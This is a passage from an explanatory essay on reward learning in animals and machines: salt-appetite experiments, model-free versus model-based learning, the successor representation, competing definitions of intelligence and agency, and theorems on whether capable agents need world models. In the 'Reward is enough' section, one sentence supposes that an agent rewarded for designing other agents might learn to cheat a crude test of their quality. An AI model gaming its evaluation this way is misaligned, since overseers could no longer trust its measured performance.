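value of the lever = P(salt | lever) × U(salt, state of the body)

P(salt | lever) is the probability, which the rat learned in training, that salt follows the lever. U is how good salt is for a body in a given state. If salt always follows the lever, and U is −1 for a normal rat and +1 for a rat short of salt, the lever's value switches from −1 to +1 as soon as the rat becomes short of salt. The rat could have learned the −1 by tasting salt, but not the +1.

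All this assumes that salt appetite was new to the rats, and Byrnes is not certain that it was. They may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and their ordinary food may have been slightly salty. In that case, they could have generalised from weak salt in a mild deficiency to very strong salt in a severe one. He thinks this is less likely than his own explanation, but worth checking. Robinson and Berridge suggest that practice with the sugar lever may also have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. Even if it did, the rats took no interest in the lever that predicted nothing.

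### Where the new value comes from

An early answer was to keep the cached value and adjust it for the state of the body. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, introduced a factor κ (kappa) that is 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training, above 1 when its appetite has grown, and below 1 when it has had its fill. In most cases κ multiplies the stored reward, so a hungry animal finds a food cue two or three times as attractive. Multiplying −1 by a positive number can never give a positive result, however, so for changes from bad to good they add the logarithm of κ instead:

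adjusted reward = r + log κ

With r at −1 and κ at about 7.4, whose natural logarithm is 2, the adjusted reward is +1.

This describes the change in the rats' behaviour without explaining how the brain produces it, and Dayan and Berridge think the brain needs more than cached values to do so. Salt deficiency has to raise the value of the salt lever without changing the value of the sugar lever. To apply the right κ to each lever, the brain needs to register which outcome that lever predicts, and a cached value doesn't include that information. They conclude that even classical conditioning, which theorists had usually treated as model-free, can use a model.

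The model may be very simple. Dayan and Berridge discuss Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a signal comes to activate some of the same brain areas as the thing it predicts. If the lever activates part of the rat's response to the taste of salt, whatever evaluates salt on the tongue could also evaluate the prediction, without search or working memory. The substitution is never complete. For example, a hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival predicts food greets and grooms the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

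The link from lever to salt is also not a full world model, because it predicts that one event will follow another but not what an action will do. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt and produced none in the test.

Byrnes proposes that innate circuits evaluate learned predictions. The rat learns to predict many specific bodily events, such as the taste of salt, as well as a general value. The specific predictions go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, old parts of the brain whose circuits, in his view, are largely fixed by the genes. Roughly, one of these circuits marks the present thought as good if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive. On this account, the injection leaves the learned prediction unchanged and alters only the innate response to it, which requires no earlier experience of salt deficiency.

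He distinguishes this from the possibility that a brain could submit an imagined meal to its reward system, much as a chess program can test an imagined position against the actual rules to find out whether it would win. In a 2020 post that he has since marked as out of date, Steve Byrnes doubted that a brain could do this, because real reward depends on thousands of receptors and on hormones throughout the body, all of which would have to be simulated for a hypothetical meal.

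Innate evaluators would account for the salt experiment, but rats do not always adjust this way. In other experiments, rats in a new bodily state will not work harder for an outcome until they have tasted it in that state. Learning an outcome's value this way is called incentive learning. Byrnes suspects that specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade quickly when the outcome is more than a few moments away, while general value reaches much further back. In the salt experiment, the squirt came the instant the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that presses a lever for a drink usually has to walk somewhere else to get it.

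Byrnes finds support in an experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983. In his simplified account, rats lived for a while in a cage with two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the rest it was the other way round. The experimenters then made all the rats severely short of salt, shut both doors and disconnected the lever. Rats that planned ahead should have pressed more if the lever used to open the salt-water door. The two groups pressed equally often, although both were affected by the salt deficiency and by how much salt water they had tasted in training. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which made them generally eager, and that pressing the lever was an obvious thing for an eager rat to do.

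This reading is plausible, and any theory of planning in rats has to explain the result, but the timing proposal isn't settled. Byrnes allows that salt and sugar water might simply differ. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified, since some bodily predictions in people seem to reach further ahead than he had claimed.

Evidence from the brain fits an innate evaluator outside the cortex fairly well. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study in which rats without a neocortex, the large outer layer involved in much of learning and planning, could still revalue what they had learned when they became short of salt. The role of dopamine is less clear. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. In the areas that make and receive dopamine, they found much more Fos when the salt lever and the deficiency occurred together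 than with the deficiency alone. This suggests that dopamine, which many researchers had linked to cached values, can also reflect a prediction made with a model. But when Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of these areas, rats that were short of salt wanted salt as much as before. This experiment measured appetite for salt itself, not attraction to a lever that predicts it, so both findings could be right.

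### Deciding which system to follow

An animal that evaluates actions using both cached values and a model will sometimes get conflicting estimates of which action is best. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and acts on the more certain one.

A model makes good use of limited experience, because every observation about where an action leads can improve every plan that includes the action. But searching the model takes a lot of computation and introduces errors that practice does not remove. Cached values are inaccurate at first, since the temporal-difference rule uses one guess to correct another, but they keep improving and are quick to look up. For example, after 100 presses the cached value of pressing might typically be wrong by 0.4 and the planner's estimate by 0.2. The planner controls behavior because its estimate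 is more accurate, so the rat responds to devaluation. After 500 presses the errors might be 0.1 and 0.15, so the cached value controls behavior and pressing has become a habit.

This system can go wrong when the pellets lose their value. The cached value is then out of date, but its uncertainty hasn't risen, so the rat acts on a false estimate that still looks precise.

The same account might explain why rats sometimes have to taste an outcome again after their bodily state changes. On this view, the planner can work out the new value, but its estimate is so uncertain in an unfamiliar state that the cached value determines behavior until the rat has tasted the outcome. In the case of the salt lever, Dayan and Berridge suggest that this kind of prediction is less uncertain than a plan because it doesn't include an estimate of what the animal's own action will achieve. The prediction could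 then override the cached value at once.

#### The two-step task

In 2011, Daw and four colleagues introduced a test for people called the two-step task. Each round begins with a choice between two options, A and B, which leads to one of two second stages, here called the red room and the blue room. In a typical version, A leads to the red room 70 per cent of the time and the blue room 30 per cent of the time, and B has the reverse odds. The person then makes a second choice inside the room, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

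Rounds with an unusual move help distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose someone picks A, ends up in the blue room against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner credits A, since A came before the win, and tends to pick it again. A planner learns that the blue room is worth visiting. If the blue room is worth 1 and the red room 0, then A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.7, so the planner switches to B. After an ordinary move and a win, both would repeat their choice.

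On average, people's choices reflected both model-free learning and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat the first choice regardless of what had led to the win, as in model-free learning, but the effect also depended on whether the move had been common or rare, as in planning. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, note that later studies have linked the planning part to other mental abilities much more readily than the model-free part. One explanation they offer is that the task measures planning better.

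### Doubts about the division

Behavior can show a mixture of two patterns without two systems producing it. Collins and Cockburn argue that people's learning varies in far more than two ways, and that an analysis with a single scale from model-free to model-based has to give everyone a score, whatever strategy they use. Some people repeat a choice after a win and change it after a loss, which requires only a memory of the last round. Others follow superstitions or switch after two wins in a row.

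Some methods also belong on both sides. After learning the result of one choice, a person may use a model to infer what the other choice would have brought, and then update the cached values of both. Such a person uses a model to learn but not to plan. Conversely, a model-free learner with a good memory can pass for a planner. If it treats "lever while hungry" and "lever while thirsty" as two different situations, with a cached value for each, its behaviour will change as soon as its bodily state does. (This needs experience in both states, so it wouldn't explain the salt result.)

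#### Habits without values

Miller and colleagues question whether habits involve values at all. They propose that a habit is a tendency to repeat what one has usually done in a situation. Each time an agent takes an action, the tendency to take it again grows a little, whether or not a reward follows. A separate system chooses actions by their value, and if it keeps choosing the same action, that action becomes a habit.

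In a simulation, an agent chose between two actions. For the first 1,000 trials, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did. Then the two swapped. The value-based system soon favoured B, but the habit system still favoured A long after the swap and changed only once the agent had been choosing B fairly consistently.

An agent of this kind also develops habits with long practice and ignores devaluation, so the usual test can't distinguish a cached value from a mere tendency to repeat an action. Evidence from the brain gives some reason to think that habits come from the tendency to repeat. Model-free and model-based calculations seem to involve largely the same circuits, mainly those that animals need for goal-directed action rather than habits. Miller and colleagues suggest that both kinds of calculation may belong to one goal-directed system that uses values, and that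 habits form a separate system that doesn't use them.

If they are right, the rat that kept pressing after 500 pellets is weaker evidence about cached values than psychologists had assumed. It would have had something closer to Thorndike's connection between a situation and a response, though repetition alone could have strengthened it.

They also describe a quite different way of dividing behaviour, by whether an agent keeps track of what it is uncertain about. For example, food in a T-shaped maze may be on the left or the right, and a coloured sign at the foot shows which. An agent that maps each situation directly to an action heads for one of the arms and is wrong half the time. An agent with beliefs about where the food might be looks at the sign first. When the food has stayed on the same side for long enough, this agent stops checking and goes directly to the food, which looks just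 like a habit.

#### The wrong model

A planner can also behave like a model-free learner because its model is wrong. The person who chose A, landed in the blue room and won may not realise that unusual moves are random. If she thinks the options have swapped, so that A now leads to the blue room 70 per cent of the time, then A is worth 0.7 to her and B 0.3, and she picks A again. The experimenter would count this choice as model-free, although she planned it. Collins and Cockburn make the same point about devaluation. To pass the test, an animal has to update its goal, search its model for a way to reach it, and act on the result. A failure at any of these steps can look like a habit.

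Dayan and Berridge suggest that this could happen after long training if the prediction loses its detail. A rat that used to expect one kind of pellet might now expect only "something tasty". Making that kind of pellet disgusting would then do little to reduce the rat's wish to press until it got the pellet and tasted it. They compare this to smelling food from a building as you walk past at lunchtime. You may feel hungry even if you can't tell what is cooking. If you have read that street food in the area is unhygienic, the smell may appeal to you less, which would be hard to explain if the smell had only a stored value.

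Tolman offered a similar explanation for results that didn't fit his own view. In a 1952 experiment, rats that had always run a maze thirsty kept heading for the water when they were suddenly hungry, and ignored the place with food. He suggested that long training had narrowed their cognitive maps.

A 2004 study by Peter Holland offers some evidence that an animal can expect the same food in more than one way. After training rats for a long time, Holland made a food disgusting to them and then presented a signal for it. The rats put their heads into the food dish less often, so they had registered the change. Yet the signal still made them work harder at the action that used to produce that food. A detailed prediction of the food might have controlled their approach to the dish, while a vaguer one made them work harder. But a stored value could also have made them work harder, and it isn't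 clear that the experiment can rule this out.

#### Between a stored value and a model

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, sits between cached values and full planning. For each situation, the agent stores how often it can expect to reach every other situation from there, counting later visits for less. It stores separately how rewarding each situation is, and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

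V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, discounted for delay. R(s′) is the reward in s′, and Σ is the sum over all the situations the agent might reach.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, sees a light come on, and then gets a pellet. Ignoring discounting, the rat expects 1 pellet per press. While a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 1 × 1 = 1. If illness makes the pellet worthless, the rat changes R, the pellet's value, to 0, and the value of pressing drops to 0 at once. The rat passes the devaluation test without searching through future steps. Collins and Cockburn note that a model-free learning rule applied to this kind of representation can reproduce some behaviour that people take as a sign of planning.

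The rat with the successor representation would not adjust at once to a different change. Suppose the pellets are as good as ever, but the experimenter takes the lever away and shows the rat several times that nothing now follows the light. When the lever returns, a planner works out that the lever leads to the light and the light leads to nothing, so pressing is worth 0. The rat with the successor representation still expects one pellet for each press, because it stored the total and not the steps, and it will keep pressing until it learns a new count.

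## What it takes to count as intelligent

Most people would call a planner more intelligent than a rat with a successor representation, since the planner can adjust immediately to more kinds of change. Whether the rat is intelligent at all depends on the definition of intelligence, which experts have never agreed on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) cites a 1986 survey in which two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions.

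Four kinds of definition of intelligence are relevant to simple reward learners. The first requires success in many environments, the second efficient learning, the third action based on beliefs and desires, and the fourth the right kind of internal process.

### Success in many environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through definitions by psychologists and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

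Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes in actions and sends back observations and rewards. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
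- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A learner that earns a reward of 0.8 in each of the two simple environments and nothing in the third scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A specialist that earns a reward of 1 in the complicated environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001.

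Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a specialist of this sort. Legg and Hutter compare it with a simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward came next. Nine times out of ten, the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment, so it ranks above Deep Blue. The program is a model-free learner, and on this definition it already has a little intelligence.

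Extra abilities can raise an agent's score, as an example with a playground slide shows. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step, while climbing earns nothing until the next step, when the agent slides down and gets a larger reward. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. The basic program considers only the next reward, so it stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance. A program that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. A temporal-difference learner that could tell whether it was at the top would also learn to climb, because value would pass back from the slide to the climb. The example shows the benefit of taking later reward into account, which an agent can do without a model.

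The formula has no term for how the agent works inside. When critics object that it leaves out consciousness, Legg and Hutter reply that consciousness matters for their purposes only if it measurably affects performance. Their definition therefore doesn't require a world model, a self-model or consciousness, although a high score might still depend on one of them.

No program can compute K exactly for every environment, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) replaces the definition with a version that can be run. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic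 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The choice of weights greatly affects scores. Legg and Hutter allow that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### Learning a lot from a little

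Chollet thinks that performance is the wrong thing to measure. Designers can make a system perform well by building in the answers or by giving it unlimited practice, and neither makes it any better at handling something new. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Roughly, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

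and the total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the solution that is still missing given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

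Suppose a learner has to label points on a line, and training has shown that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that everything above 0 is true. If the next point is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Even the simplest rule that fits past cases can therefore fail on new ones.

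Suppose two learners with priors of 0.1 both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, they score 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. A program that could do the task from the start has nothing left to generalise, so it scores 0. In Chollet's view, the intelligence behind such a program belongs to the engineer, and the program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it.

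Chollet's measure is closer to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence than it first appears. Legg and Hutter leave out computing resources because a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But their sum includes the reward an agent earns while it is still learning, so slow learners score lower. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat inborn knowledge. An animal whose genes gave it a good response to every situation could score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure and close to zero on Chollet's. Chollet's measure gives the goose no credit for rolling its egg back into the nest, however useful that movement is.

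Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says that others may be valid too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that our loose everyday notion reduces to it. This seems right, since an elderly judge who learns slowly but rarely gets a case wrong would do badly on Chollet's measure, yet few people would call her unintelligent. Chollet's own test applies the definition using puzzles made of coloured grids, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure a talent for that type of puzzle.

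### Acting on beliefs and desires

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argue that an animal's behaviour counts as intentional action when the animal acts because it wants an outcome and believes that the action will bring it about. Experimenters can test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing what the action does.

Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the second test. A hungry chick that runs to a bowl of food appears to know that running will get it there. In a 1986 experiment, Wayne Hershberger made the bowl move in the same direction as the chick at twice the speed. The bowl moved further away when the chick ran towards it, and the chick could reach it only by walking in the opposite direction. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food need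 not depend on any belief about what approaching achieves.

The definition based on belief and desire was meant for intentional action, and applying it to intelligence is a further step. If it is applied that way, intelligence requires at least a minimal world model by definition, because a belief that pressing a lever produces pellets is information about the effect of an action. An animal with one such belief and one such desire would count as intelligent.

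The same ability separates Dennett's Popperian creatures, which test actions internally, from his Skinnerian ones, which rely on trial and error. Trial and error works well unless the first mistake is fatal. Dennett named Popperian creatures after Karl Popper, who said that testing ideas in advance allows our hypotheses to die in our stead. The internal test needs a good deal of accurate information about the world, or the creature will discard the wrong actions. For Dennett, both creatures generate options and test them, but they differ in where the test takes place. He can therefore treat Popperian creatures as cleverer while still granting Skinnerian ones some intelligence.

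### Block's lookup table

These definitions leave open whether a process too crude to call intelligent could produce good behaviour. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that it could. He was criticising a version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The view he criticised holds that a machine has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types.

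Imagine that a team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always responds sensibly. They store them all in a machine. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with this line and types the reply. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the next one, and so on for an hour. The argument then runs as follows:

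1. If conversational intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity has it, whatever goes on inside.
2. The machine has the capacity.
3. The machine has no intelligence, since it only looks up lines that other people composed.
4. Conversational intelligence is therefore more than the capacity to respond sensibly. It also depends on how the system produces its responses.

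Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, so it doesn't matter if nobody could build it. He accepts that it may be physically impossible. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible sentences at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ different sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10⁸⁰). But a definition of intelligence should hold in imaginary cases too, because its purpose is to state what intelligence is. Defining a bachelor as a man with an untidy flat would be wrong even if all married men happened to be tidy, because a married man could be untidy.

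This reply refutes a definition of intelligence as the ability to converse well, but it has less force against the claim that conversing well is evidence of intelligence. If no lookup table of this size can exist, then anything that converses well for an hour must be using some other method, and its conversation is still good evidence that it is intelligent.

Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Legg and Hutter discuss the machine and reject the premise outright. They do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it really can succeed in a huge range of environments. Chollet's definition supports Block's verdict, because the table holds the whole solution before the conversation starts. But reaching that verdict requires knowing what the machine contained at the beginning, which the judge can't learn from the replies alone.

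A reward learner may also look up what to do. The rat that always turns left does so because "left" has a high cached value. But Block attributes his machine's intelligence to the programmers who wrote its replies, whereas the rat learned its values from its own experience of food. Block's argument therefore does not show that learners of cached values lack intelligence. It rules out one kind of process but does not settle which kinds are sufficient, so it also doesn't establish that intelligence requires a model or consciousness.

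### Brooks's robots

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for almost the opposite of the belief-and-desire view in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Robots at the time usually built a description of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. They were slow, and they often failed when someone moved a chair. Brooks connected sensing to action much more directly, in layers. In his robot Allen, the bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. A higher layer could override a lower one. Because Brooks considered the world "its own best model", Allen had no central description of the room and used its sensors again whenever it had to locate the chair.

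Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and sense their surroundings well, and a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert reasoning. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an agent can move and sense well.

The robots are good evidence that competent movement doesn't require a detailed internal map. They are weaker evidence about cases where the relevant facts are out of sight. If a rat in a corridor has to decide whether to run to a box it can't yet see, looking again won't help. David Kirsh similarly argued the same year that Brooks's approach would struggle with activities that depend on more than what the creature can currently perceive. Around that time Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's laboratory, built a robot that stored landmarks as a network of linked units and used the links to find its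 way back to them. The robot still had no central description, but it could use the network to work out where a route would lead, so the network counts as a world model by the definition used here.

The evolutionary argument is also weak. How long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to its complexity, since a complicated ability might evolve quickly once it became useful.

### Five test cases

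The definitions are easier to compare when we apply them to the same systems.

**The thermostat** switches on the heating when the temperature drops. It never learns.

**The digger wasp** drags a captured cricket to her nest and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then pulls it in. In a story that Dennett and others made famous, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the check. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the nest again, and she will do this forty times in a row. *The Sphex Story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the history of this account and finds that the evidence was always mixed. Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the repetition in the nineteenth century, also saw wasps from another colony give up the check after a few rounds and pull the cricket straight in. The table below judges the routine as the famous version describes it, although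 many actual wasps are more flexible.

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* lives among mangrove roots and has 24 eyes but no central brain. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put some in a round tank with pale grey stripes on the wall, which would have looked to them like distant roots. At first the jellyfish often bumped into the wall. Within about eight minutes they kept roughly 50 per cent further away from it and touched it half as often.

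TD-Gammon was a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. After each roll, it listed the legal moves, used a neural network to estimate how good each resulting position was, and picked the move that led to the best one. The network learned these estimates by temporal-difference learning over more than a million games against itself, and the program played nearly as well as the best humans.

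TD-Gammon, a common textbook example of learned values, also used a small built-in model, the rules of backgammon, to predict the result of each move. Its network estimated the chances of an ordinary win and a double win separately. If the points for a double win had changed, the program could have changed its moves without new training, much as the successor representation adjusts to a bad pellet.

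**The planning rat** stops pressing a lever when the pellets it produces become disgusting.

| Case | Success in many environments | Efficient learning | Beliefs and desires about outcomes | Right inner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | None | No | No |
| Wasp's nest routine | Very little | None | No | Probably not |
| Box jellyfish | A little | Some, over a very small range of tasks | No evidence | Open |
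| TD-Gammon | Very little, since it plays one game | None in the finished player, a little in the learning process that produced it | Borderline | Open |
| Planning rat | Probably the most of the five | Probably the most of the five | Yes | Probably |

These verdicts apply the definitions to cases their inventors mostly did not discuss. The last column involves the most guesswork because Block doesn't specify the right process. TD-Gammon's network is at least not a lookup table, since backgammon has far too many positions to store and the program could evaluate positions it had never encountered.

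TD-Gammon gets mixed results because the definitions assess different things. A person who plays backgammon at that level must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere, so we take skill at the game as a sign of general intelligence. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill in some other way. The jellyfish learned in minutes, but the table does not imply that Chollet must rank it above TD-Gammon, because he allows comparisons only between systems that can learn the same tasks to the same level.

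None of the four definitions mentions a self-model or consciousness. An animal or program may still need one or the other to do well on one of these definitions, but showing that would take evidence about how minds work, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

### Which reward learners are agents

Machine learning researchers call every reinforcement learner an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks whether they are right to. He looks for the minimum that distinguishes agents from everything else, which is less than most definitions of intelligence require.

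He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at the pellets, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. According to Dretske, pecking is now an action, because the bird learned to do it partly as a result of the link between the state and the pellets. A thermostat has an internal state that goes with cold and switches on the heating, but it did not learn this response, so it is not an agent.

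Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" when its internal state matched pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. During training, AlexNet received the correct answer for each picture, and its own answers had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its action helps determine the situation it faces next. It can learn to give up a small reward now to reach a situation where a larger one is available. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and makes it a further condition of agency.

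By this standard the learner of cached values is an agent, because the temporal-difference rule credits actions that brought no reward themselves but led to it later. The wasp's status is less clear. Dennett objected to Dretske that evolution or a designer might link state to behaviour in the right way just as well as learning does. Butlin mentions the objection but, for the sake of argument, accepts that agents must learn. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that they must because an agent has to control what it does, and a creature gains control by finding out for itself which behaviour works. His example is a program that learns to block an attacker by interpreting its signals, although nothing in the program represents a reason or an intention.

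In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2024), the learners that act for a reason are those that use a model of the environment to search ahead. In the T-shaped maze, a planner turns left partly because it predicts that there is food on the left. A learner of cached values turns left because of the value it has stored for that turn, which doesn't indicate that the turn leads to food.

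Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that learners without a model can have intentions too. They compare these learners to people acting quickly from habit. An experienced driver changes gear without deliberating, and we still say that she did it on purpose. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because on one of the accounts they draw on, a habitual action is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. The driver presumably did so when she was learning, whereas a program that has learned only by trial and error never did.

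### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "may be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To do this well, it needs to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its food and keep it from other squirrels. Pursuing a simple reward in a complicated world therefore requires many abilities. Silver and his co-authors conjectured that a powerful enough reward learner in a rich enough environment could develop general intelligence.

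Silver and his co-authors argue that reward is enough for perception, language, social intelligence and several other abilities. Alexander replies in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* that a list of examples can't show that reward is enough for every ability. People can also design reinforcement learners, and it isn't obvious that reward is enough for that. If someone shows that a reward learner can learn chess, we can ask whether one can learn to design a chess learner, and then whether one can learn to design the designer. Each success leaves another ability to check, so going through abilities one at a time will never finish the proof.

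Another problem with rewarding an agent for designing other agents is that, if every design earns the same reward, the agent will do best by producing simple ones as fast as it can. To reward good designs, the environment needs some measure of how good an agent is. Universal intelligence would be a natural choice, but no one can compute it exactly, so the environment would have to use a cruder test that the agent might learn to cheat. Alexander's argument leaves the conjecture unproven but does not show that it is false.

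Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected in 2022 to the conjecture that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence. They argued that a single reward number may not be enough for agents with conflicting goals. An animal that needs both food and water, for example, can't always trade one for the other at a fixed rate. The conjecture is also hard to test. If a reward learner fails to become intelligent, defenders of the conjecture can always say that the learner wasn't powerful enough or that its environment was too simple.

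Even if the conjecture is true, an intelligent agent may still need a world model. Silver and his co-authors claim that a good enough learner pursuing reward will acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly requires, and these could include predicting the effects of actions. AlphaZero, a program whose success at the board game Go helped to inspire the paper, was rewarded only for the result of the game, but it planned its moves by searching through possible future positions, using rules that its designers had supplied. In a maze where the food often moves, the agent that earns the most reward may well be one that has learned a map.

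## Whether broad competence requires a model of the world

A map would help any agent in a maze where the food keeps moving, but it is a much stronger claim that no agent could do well at a wide range of tasks without a model of the world. Brooks rejected that claim based on evidence from his robots, while other researchers have tried to prove it mathematically.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator holds some quantity steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the title were literally true, anything that controlled its surroundings well would have to contain information about how they work.

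The theorem itself is weaker. Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the result, which is lower when the result is more predictable. Choosing at random between two responses never makes the result more predictable than sticking to the better one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, explain that the theorem therefore establishes, under several strong assumptions, only that the best regulator has a deterministic policy, which always gives the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby called this policy a model because it assigns an action to each state, much as a map assigns a mark to each town.

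Suppose a caretaker has to keep a wine cellar at a steady temperature. The cellar stays at 12 degrees whenever the door is shut, whether the weather is hot, mild or freezing, so his best policy is always to shut the door. This policy assigns an action to each kind of weather, so by Conant and Ashby's standard it is a model of the weather. But the action never changes, so someone watching him couldn't tell whether it was hot or freezing outside. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, add that Conant and Ashby's theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

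### Working out the world from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove something closer to the slogan. They give a procedure for working out how an environment behaves from the choices of an agent that can achieve many different goals in it.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. For example, pushing a stiff door might open it 70 per cent of the time. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error. The agent can see which state it is in, it has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

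The simplest goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of subgoals. "Go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. Depth doesn't measure time, so "eventually reach the kitchen" has a depth of 1 even if the walk takes an hour. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot can succeed either by carrying out a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm.

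The agent receives a goal and picks actions. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent learned or what is inside it.

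#### The either-or goals

Suppose we want to find out what a robot's choices imply about the stiff door. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Begin by turning left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Begin by turning right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot returns to the door after each push. It can't make the door open more or less often, so all that matters is which alternative it commits to with its first move. We repeat the question with increasing values of k and note the value at which the robot switches from right to left.

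| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

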